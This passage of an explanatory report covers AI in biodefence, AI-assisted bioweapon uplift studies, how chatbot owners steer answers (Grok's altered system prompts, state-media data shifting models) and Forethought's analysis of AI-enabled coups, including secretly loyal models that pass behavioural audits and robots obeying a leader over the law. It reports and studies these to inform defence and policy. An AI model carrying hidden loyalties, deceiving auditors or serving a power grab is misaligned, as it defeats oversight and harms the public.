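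*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in biological monitoring, and calls for monitoring systems that are always ready. AI might improve the sampling. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, designed proteins could capture and concentrate a pathogen, which would make it easier to detect.

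Forethought suggests that once an outbreak has started, AI could also make contact-tracing apps much better by analysing detailed information about each person's exposure. Such an app would need data on where people go and whom they meet, so its operator would have a surveillance system that could outlast the epidemic. Wastewater testing carries less of this risk because a sample from a whole town doesn't identify anyone, although a sample from a single building comes closer to doing so.

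### Cleaning indoor air

An outbreak grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. If each infects three others, transmission has to fall by two thirds to stop the growth, and by more than that to make the outbreak shrink. In general, if each case infects R others, the reduction needed to stop growth is 1 − 1/R, which is half when R is 2 and about 93 per cent when R is 15, roughly the value for measles. The calculation is the same for a natural flu and an engineered virus, so defenders can start cutting transmission before they know what the pathogen is.

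Cleaning the air can reduce transmission of airborne pathogens. Filters trap the particles that carry them. *Far-UVC* lamps emit a kind of ultraviolet light that inactivates pathogens but barely penetrates skin or eyes. Some vapours also inactivate pathogens, but researchers still have to establish whether people could use them continuously.

If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, the concentration of virus in the room settles at a level inversely proportional to how fast the room gets clean air. For example, if ventilation gives a classroom two roomfuls of clean air an hour, adding a filter that cleans another six would raise the total to eight and cut the amount of virus in the air to a quarter. People sitting very close to the infected person would benefit less, because they breathe in some of the virus before it mixes with the rest of the air.

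AI adds little here, since a filter works the same way regardless of what software anyone has. The slow step is installing equipment in millions of buildings. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* uses fire sprinklers as a benchmark, and only about 40 per cent of American commercial buildings have them. Intercept is a $500 million philanthropic fund launched in June 2026 to develop air-cleaning equipment and broad preventive medicines. Its backers include Stripe, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bill Gates. Intercept wants equipment that removes more than 75 per cent of infectious particles from the air, as the classroom filter does, and that could reach more than half of the indoor spaces that matter for transmission.

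Intercept heard three explanations for why demand has been weak. Outside a pandemic, few people see indoor air as urgent. Buyers also find it hard to compare products, because the market lacks accepted tests and experienced installers. And although the equipment removes pathogens well in controlled conditions, showing that it reduces illness in real buildings is much harder. If a school's filters prevent half the infections that happen in class, but pupils catch half their infections at home or on the bus, total infections fall by only a quarter. A trial in a few schools could easily miss an effect of that size. Intercept plans to pay for trials as demanding as the final trials of a new drug, and it has recruited companies such as JP Morgan and Meta to advise on what buyers need.

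### Designing vaccines and drugs

AI can propose proteins that bind to a virus or train the immune system to recognise it. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that some groups have already designed proteins that bind to the influenza virus and to the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. But an AI that instantly produced the same design for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine would have saved only a few days. Moderna settled the design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December.

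Most of the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. In Moderna's main trial, about 15,000 people received the vaccine and a similar number received a placebo. Researchers then waited for some of them to catch COVID-19. By the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had developed the disease, a reduction of about 94 per cent. AI might help organisers choose places where the virus is about to spread, or help regulators review the results faster, but researchers would still have to wait for volunteers to be exposed in daily life and for rare side effects to appear.

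Computer-designed proteins can pass clinical trials. In 2022, after a trial with about 4,000 adults, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that University of Washington scientists had designed by computer. They used older software than today's AI models, so the approval is stronger evidence for computer design in general than for any current model. The approval also came 18 months after the first COVID-19 vaccines.

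AI may therefore help most before an outbreak, when there is time for trials. Intercept aims for a shot, spray or pill that prevents more than 75 per cent of symptomatic respiratory infections from many kinds of virus. Vaccines described as universal would not be enough, because they usually target only one family of viruses. Some alternatives would work without recognising the virus. One would activate the body's general antiviral defences, ideally without the inflammation that makes a cold unpleasant. Another would coat the nose to keep viruses out, but the coating would have to last long enough to be practical. New protein design tools could help with both, for instance by engineering versions of the body's own antiviral signals that have fewer side effects.

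Testing would take longer than for a treatment because healthy people would take these products, so regulators will accept very little risk of harm and require very large, long trials. Intercept hopes for mid-stage trial results for some existing candidates in three to four years, and it expects earlier-stage projects to need more than five to seven years to reach the market. When it surveyed about 40 scientists, drug company leaders, investors and regulatory experts, they named lack of funding as the most likely reason for failure, ahead of technical difficulty. Common infections kill too few people to attract pandemic funders, and insurers pay more for treating severe diseases than for preventing mild ones.

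Even an excellent product would probably need to be combined with cleaner air. Suppose a shot gives 90 per cent protection and 60 per cent of people take it, an uptake that Intercept considers a realistic ceiling. The shot then prevents 54 per cent of transmission, less than the 67 per cent needed when each case infects three others. Each case still infects 1.38 others, so the outbreak keeps growing. Now suppose air cleaning also removes 75 per cent of the virus from half of the places where people infect one another. If infections fall in proportion, transmission drops by a further 37.5 per cent. Each case then infects 0.86 others, and the outbreak shrinks.

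The margin is small. If the shot gave only 75 per cent protection, the same calculation would give 1.03, and infections would still grow slowly. Most seasonal viruses spread less easily than this example assumes, so a weaker combination could be enough for them.

### How much AI helps attackers

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. AI can also help novices with biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on problems they could solve at a computer. The AI group was about four times as accurate, and it beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted.

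Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards off, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

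So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the need for hands-on skills only partly explained the 2025 trial's result. The analysis, for RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, used the participants' conversations with the models to show that the AI had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also cope better with badly worded questions, which matters because the models in Zhang's study often did better alone than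 with a novice asking the questions. The 2025 trial is therefore reassuring about the models of that summer, but it is weak evidence about those available now. It also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist, who can spot bad advice and already knows how to handle the equipment, might gain more.

AI help in the laboratory would raise the risk of an attack by less than it raises novices' success. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. In that case, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This suggests that they see laboratory skill as one obstacle among several, but a doubling of the risk would still be very serious.

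There is little public evidence of real attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have helped develop weapons, among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts over them. Anthropic did not claim that these users meant harm, and the same research can serve medicine. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that in October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said AI could change the threat from biological weapons but the outcome he feared had not yet happened. Companies can limit the most sensitive help to vetted users, but this does not restrict the use of capable open-weight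 models.

### Whether defence can keep pace

Attackers also have physical work to do, and the 2025 trial suggests that this work still stops most beginners. But they do not need a regulator's approval, a factory or the cooperation of millions of people. Defenders also lack the conditions that can eventually favour them in software, because the number of possible pathogens is practically unlimited and every vaccine dose costs money to make. If AI removes planning mistakes on both sides at the same rate, the side with less physical work left is likely to gain more.

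Defenders who start work only after an outbreak begins will therefore struggle. Even if they could develop a vaccine in 100 days, infections that double every three days would double 33 times in the meantime. In principle, one infection could become more infections than there are people in the world, although the virus would begin to run out of people to infect long before that.

Partial protection that is already in place can make a large difference, even if it is too weak to stop an outbreak. In a simple model where each case infects three others and infections double every three days, stopping growth requires cutting transmission by two thirds. If transmission is only halved, each case still infects 1.5 others, but the doubling time grows to about eight days. Over 100 days, new infections would multiply about 5,000 times instead of billions of times, and the vaccine would arrive while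 most people were still uninfected.

Filters, far-UVC lamps, good masks and staying at home when ill all slow an airborne outbreak, even when nobody has identified the pathogen. They do much less against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects. Metagenomic sequencing can also detect unknown pathogens, but it only gives a warning. Screening and most vaccines depend on knowing the threat, or at least what it does, so they are the most vulnerable to an attacker who designs something new. Strong general defences might also discourage attacks, as the title of the Harvard report implies, because an attacker who expects an outbreak to die out has less to gain. They would not deter someone who misjudges them or does not care about the result.

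General defences also need less central control. *d/acc* (2025), which sets out Buterin's programme, describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042 that people defeat mostly by themselves. In the story, wastewater monitoring has already stopped two outbreaks. This time most buildings filter their air, pocket testers beep when they detect the virus, and about 60 per cent of people respond by putting on a mask and staying at home if they test positive. Each case soon infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak ends within two months without lockdowns. Nobody has to trust a single company or government, because the testers' data stay private and anyone can use the published vaccine instructions. But someone has to pay for the filters years before the virus appears, and Intercept found that few buyers see the need.

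## How the owner of an AI system can shape what people believe

A chatbot's answers depend on decisions by its owner that users seldom see. The owner is whoever controls how the system learns and runs, usually a company and sometimes, in practice, one person. At least one owner has openly set out to change political answers he disliked, and experiments show that slanted answers can change people's opinions. How much this matters in ordinary life is less clear, partly because people can choose among rival systems.

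### Five points of control

Imagine that a water company owns a popular chatbot, and residents ask it whether the company's new dam is safe. The company could influence the answer at five points:

1. *Training data.* When it collects the text from which the model learns, the company could leave out engineers' critical reports or add thousands of articles that praise the dam.
2. *Fine-tuning.* This is further training on a smaller set of examples, which the company could fill with reassuring answers.
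3. *Hidden instructions.* A *system prompt* is text that the operator places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might tell the model to treat critics of the dam as unreliable.
4. *Choice of sources.* Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the company could put its own press releases at the top of the results.
5. *Default wording.* The answer could open with the dam's benefits and leave a reported crack to the last line. Most readers would come away reassured.

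An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and restore the old one before anybody has tested the new one. Fine-tuning takes longer because the operator has to collect data and train the model, but it doesn't need much data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of ideologically slanted examples shifted a model's positions across topics.

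Every developer has to make such choices. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of the training data, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses the opposing views. That is also steering, but they published the policy and their reasons, so critics can dispute both.

### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is the best-documented case, because its developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), has had to explain several changes in public. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on X. For a few hours the bot kept bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics (404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). xAI said that someone had bypassed its normal review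 and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The company had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), and it has since published Grok's system prompts.

In July, xAI officially changed Grok's instructions. The new ones told it to assume that some information from the media was biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, Fortune (2025) reported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims the same day (NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed old code that had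 been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. It said the fault was independent of the underlying model. If so, a brief change to the surrounding software was enough to cause this behaviour.

Soon afterwards, the researcher Simon Willison found that Grok was looking up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). xAI acknowledged that its new model, Grok 4, had aligned its answers with what Musk might have said, and rewrote the prompt to ask for independent analysis (MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*).

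Musk has also intervened openly. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of his own (Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). Musk could change Grok's politics, but not precisely. The *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under successive system prompts (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData (2025)).

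A later test found a much stronger pattern, though its cause is less clear. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of 479 American election races, and repeated each question three times. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports that when the models named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 per cent of the time. Of all answers, including refusals and other candidates, Grok chose the Republican in 66 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 75 per cent.

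Grok's choices seem to depend heavily on its sources. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). With search turned off, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, although that version of the test also listed the candidates and their parties, which may have contributed to the refusals. The researchers also noticed extra, invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests (Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026)), so a published system prompt may not include every instruction Grok receives.

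All these answers came through a developer interface. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect what ChatGPT users see. A slant also does not prove that an owner wanted it, since a model can pick one up from its training text.

### Influence without ownership

Governments can use training data to influence models they do not own. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web pages of the kind developers use for training. They found that 1.64 per cent of the documents, more than 3.1 million, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. This was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those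 sites would leave most of the material in place.

The researchers then trained a small open-weight model on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave answers in Chinese that were, almost 80 per cent of the time, more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model had called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democratic country.

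Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the team looked for indirect signs. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 per cent. The team also looked at 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government when answering in that language. Each result has other possible explanations, but together they make a good case. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the comparison with current models and found that they all still give more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English.

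Publishers who block the programs that collect web pages may be increasing the influence of state-controlled media on AI systems. In English, state-controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the state media pages that Li and colleagues found for 2013 and 93 per cent of those for 2025. Much of the recent jump came from editorially independent public broadcasters opting out of collection. All state media together made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025 but 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, so speakers of small languages are much more exposed. Li and colleagues also gave models one country's state media before asking them about territorial disputes, and the answers shifted towards that country's claims. An owner could shift a chatbot's answers in the same way by choosing what text to give it.

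### Whether slanted answers change minds

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell a model to argue a case. An owner's influence can be harder to notice, because it reaches people who only wanted information or help. Early studies, including one by Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, tested whether autocomplete suggestions from a slanted model affected the people writing with it. Results across these studies were mixed.

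In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with GPT-3.5 about obscure political topics and how to divide a city's budget. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking with the conservative model, Democrats on average cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants who noticed the slant were no less affected, though those who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less.

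These slants were heavy-handed, and a real owner would probably be more careful. But on topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral model moved members of both parties to the left, so an owner may influence people without meaning to.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that voters who discussed a policy with a steered model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The researchers detected no effect when the same models were not steered. This is somewhat reassuring about a model's default politics, but it is a reason to worry more about the instructions a model is given.

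Some steering follows the user's politics instead of the owner's. Just before the November 2026 elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask political questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with and without its memory of earlier conversations. In preliminary results, memory tilted answers towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small effect. The tilt seemed to come from emphasis, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. Memory also makes chatbots harder to audit, because a researcher who tests one from a fresh account will not see the answers it gives when it can draw on a user's earlier conversations.

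### Four risks of relying on AI

Even an honest owner can end up with a harmful tool. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes four risks and rates the first two as the most serious.

An AI tool may optimize for something other than truth without anyone noticing, a problem Forethought calls *epistemic misalignment*. Developers have no answer key for philosophy, for example, so they might reward explanations that readers find helpful. The model could then learn to produce satisfying explanations instead of correct ones, and a government might rely on such an explanation when deciding whether some AI systems are conscious and deserve protection.

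*Trust lock-in* occurs when an information tool keeps trust it does not deserve because it is already dominant. For example, a mediocre fact-checking assistant might win most users because it came first, then rate itself above its rivals. If a better assistant appeared, people would ask the old one about it and get a biased answer.

The third risk is a lasting information advantage. A party with the best tools for predicting how voters will react could win an election, raise more money and buy better tools for the next one. Its opponents would have to catch up with less money and worse information.

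Finally, people who let AI do their reasoning may lose the skill to check it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described voters letting chatbots research candidates for them. In one case, Claude advised voting for Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles. Someone who relies on a chatbot at every election may never learn to compare candidates' records. This loss of skill is still a fear, but AI answers already need checking. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study in which 37 to 56 per cent of Google's AI search summaries, depending on the model, made claims that their cited sources did not support.

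### Feedback loops and corrections

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that both good and bad reasoning tend to reinforce themselves. Good information helps people recognise which new tools deserve their trust, and the Scientific Revolution built on itself in this way. Misinformed people are worse at judging what to trust, and cults keep their members misinformed by cutting them off from relatives who might question the group. AI adds another feedback loop, because models learn from text that earlier models wrote.

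Whether a slant grows from one model to the next depends on how much of it people remove in between. If a slant starts at 10 points and editors and critics remove 30 per cent of it before the text is used to train each new model, it falls to 7 points, then 4.9, and soon hardly matters. If they remove nothing and each model exaggerates the slant it learned by 10 per cent, the slant roughly doubles in seven generations.

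Several forces have limited such spirals in the past. Propaganda needs many willing helpers, and the more a ruler distorts the truth, the more opposition he provokes. People who realise they have been misled look for new ways to check what they are told, and reality or news from abroad can contradict the official story. Forethought fears that AI will weaken these forces by replacing the helpers with machines, changing conditions faster than institutions can adapt, and filtering what people hear from outside. The powerful might be misled too if their own AI systems learn from the same distorted information, though they might also keep good tools for themselves.

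This argument is about what could happen, and nobody has measured the balance of these forces. Grok's history mildly supports both sides. Users spotted the crude failures within hours and xAI reversed them, but measuring the drift in ordinary answers took a systematic comparison.

### Five checkers built on one model

People often check a doubtful claim against more than one source, but this works only if the sources make different mistakes. The table compares three sets of five AI fact-checkers. Each checker is right 90 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict counts as the group's answer.

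| Five checkers | Majority is right | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| Half of each checker's errors come from a shared flaw | 94.9% | 5% |
| All built on one model and failing together | 90% | 10% |

A majority of five independent checkers is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong about the same claim. Five copies of one model are no more accurate than a single copy. In the middle case, the checkers share a flaw that misleads all of them on 5 per cent of claims, so even a thousand such checkers could not raise the majority's accuracy above 95 per cent.

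Shared errors are also harder to notice, because unanimous agreement looks like strong confirmation. Five fact-checking apps with different names may run on the same model. If that model is wrong on one claim in ten, all five apps will agree on a false verdict that often, whereas five independent checkers with the same error rate would all be wrong on only one claim in 100,000. An owner who slants the shared model changes all five verdicts at once. On X, a single company's program already writes about half of the Community Notes that users see.

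### Whether competition protects the public

If one chatbot misleads people, they can switch to another. Convovo's test gives this argument some support. Grok and GPT recommended the same candidate in fewer than 10 per cent of races, so a voter who asked both would quickly learn not to trust either one's advice without checking it.

One AI system can correct another's answer only for voters who ask both. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, which draws on a company's collection of user conversations, found that 70 to 85 per cent of people asking AI about the American parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. A correction from a smaller rival would not reach most of them. People who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican, which suggests that those who do choose a rival may pick one that confirms their politics.

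Competition also cannot correct a mistake that all the competitors share. If someone suspects a chatbot of favouring the Chinese government and asks its rivals the same question in Chinese, they will probably find the same bias, because the chatbots learned from much of the same text. Asking in English would help with most models but not with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Messing ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages.

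Companies compete on qualities that customers can judge, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that customers are bad at recognizing slant. A company could even gain users by agreeing with their views. Competition is most useful against obvious failures, such as Grok's in July 2025. To detect subtler ones, outsiders need evidence that companies won't necessarily publish. The *New York Times* could recreate earlier versions of Grok because it had the old system prompts, but a company that is quietly slanting its answers has little commercial reason to publish its prompts.

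## How exclusive access to AI can become political and military power

If an AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, its owner might not need people's agreement at all, whereas an owner who only slants a chatbot's answers still has to persuade them.

Even dictators depend on other people to fight for them, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. A few plotters, or even one, could then take over a state, including an established democracy.

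Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does the work of 90 of them, only 10 officers have to keep quiet, and the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Real officers watch one another before deciding whether to expose a plot, so the true figures would differ, but a smaller plot would still be easier to hide.

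Forethought's argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can control robots that replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought judged that existing systems were too limited to help much with a coup. It therefore argues from scenarios and from the history of ordinary coups, more than 200 of which succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

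### Three routes to a coup

AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose tension with a rival country persuades an army to replace many soldiers with robots. The president insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. Two years later he loses an election and orders the robots to close parliament. Human soldiers might have refused, but the robots obey. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. Better training might prevent it, but the developers would have to decide in advance what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal.

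Loyal AI could also help a leader who has no robots. Civil servants can delay an improper order, refuse it or leak it to a journalist, and a president who replaces them with AI removes that obstacle. Governments also often have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour could let a president use those powers to investigate every one of his opponents.

A *hidden loyalty*, where an AI system appears to serve its users but secretly works for someone else, would be harder to notice. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company replaces his staff with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Eventually the army buys one of these systems, which passes the army's security tests and waits for his instructions. If the company is far ahead, outsiders may lack the skill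 to find the loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that small test models with a hidden loyalty to one politician mostly passed audits of their behaviour, although checks of the training data caught the problem. Auditors can run those checks only if the company lets them see the data.

The remaining route is *exclusive access*, in which a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. Suppose a government brings all advanced AI development into one secret project, and only the president and a few officials can use its best hacking system. The army has bought robots that share much of their software with one another, and so have many of the same flaws. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the robots with this system, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. He would not need to control them all, because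 past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Exclusive access could also help plotters carry out a traditional coup. Coups often succeed because the plotters make their victory look certain, so that nobody resists. If most officers consulted the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the rest of the army had already joined the coup.

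Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. An obedient AI workforce can install hidden loyalties, and a president with the best AI advisers can ask them how to persuade the army to buy robots that obey him.

### How protective tools can help a plotter

Attackers can also use AI tools that find software flaws, and even security fixes can help them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Restricting access, as in Project Glasswing, gives the company and its partners an ability that others lack.

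Governments can also use disease surveillance for other purposes. In 2020 Singapore's government assured residents that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it disclosed that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and after a public outcry parliament restricted police use to serious crimes. The app did not need advanced AI, but with AI a government could analyse the contacts of a whole population instead of those of a few suspects. A country with a weaker parliament might not impose any limit.

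Emergencies can justify both deploying AI and keeping exclusive control over it. Forethought expects wars, pandemics and natural disasters to tempt heads of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight. Governments may also centralise AI development to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and rival states, and a US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Such measures could be reasonable responses to real threats, which makes them hard to oppose even when they give a few officials capabilities that nobody else can match.

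Governments that use AI to defend themselves can become dependent on the companies that supply it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects countries to increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, in software, finance and eventually war. A government that relied on one company's AI to hold off enemy drones could hardly threaten to shut that company down.

### How concentrated frontier AI is in late 2026

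Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have led the field, and Cotra judged in June 2026 that they were within a few months of one another. In April 2025, Forethought found that only these three had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, but so far no company has publicly pulled far ahead.

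Competing with the leading AI developers takes an enormous number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them were using at the end of 2025, measured as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Millions of H100 chips | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
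| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Renting provides a modest safeguard, because a cloud company that found out a customer was planning something illegal could cut it off. Most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier development, but Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

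Open-weight models give everyone else access to fairly recent capabilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail closed models on a single index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

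The delay is longer on some other measures. For hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. This may be because some open-weight models had seen the public questions, or similar ones, in training.

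These comparisons use models that companies have released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, including the version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and some people in the field want to keep future ones internal. That would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also give a few companies the exclusive access that worries Forethought. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

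### Whether a small group could succeed

AI spreads so quickly that people plotting to seize power with it might lose their advantage before they could use it. If an open-weight model matches the frontier within months, their opponents can use it to repair software, check official claims and organise resistance. But a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI research speeds up. If a company keeps a model private for six months, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, outsiders are nine months behind. If AI let the company work four times as fast as it does today, it would make three years of progress at today's pace in those nine months. Outsiders would also have fewer chips, so even with the same model they could run far fewer copies.

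Rapid diffusion is also dangerous because it lets fewer people carry out an attack. Suppose sabotaging a power grid takes 30 skilled hackers, and an open-weight model lets three people do it. If each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that it stays secret rises from 21 to 86 per cent. Many more groups could also attempt the sabotage. Most of them could cause a blackout much more easily than they could run a country, but a blackout could give a ruler an excuse to claim emergency powers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state carries out such an attack himself and blames a foreign power.

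Physical work is a more serious obstacle for someone who wants to build a private army. Forethought accepts that building one today is slow and visible, but argues that AI could design weapons in months and robots could then make them in secret. This seems the least convincing route it describes, because engineers would still have to test the weapons, and factories take time to build and need materials and electricity. A plotter who takes over the state's existing weapons avoids most of these delays. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far armies automate and who can give orders to their systems.

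Governments can also resist a company leader's attempt to take power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes in which a company leader acts alone account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

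This is less reassuring when the plotter runs the government, and scenarios involving a head of government make up most of nonplus's 23 per cent estimate. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. The figures rest largely on gut feeling, so they are more useful for comparing the routes than for judging the overall risk.

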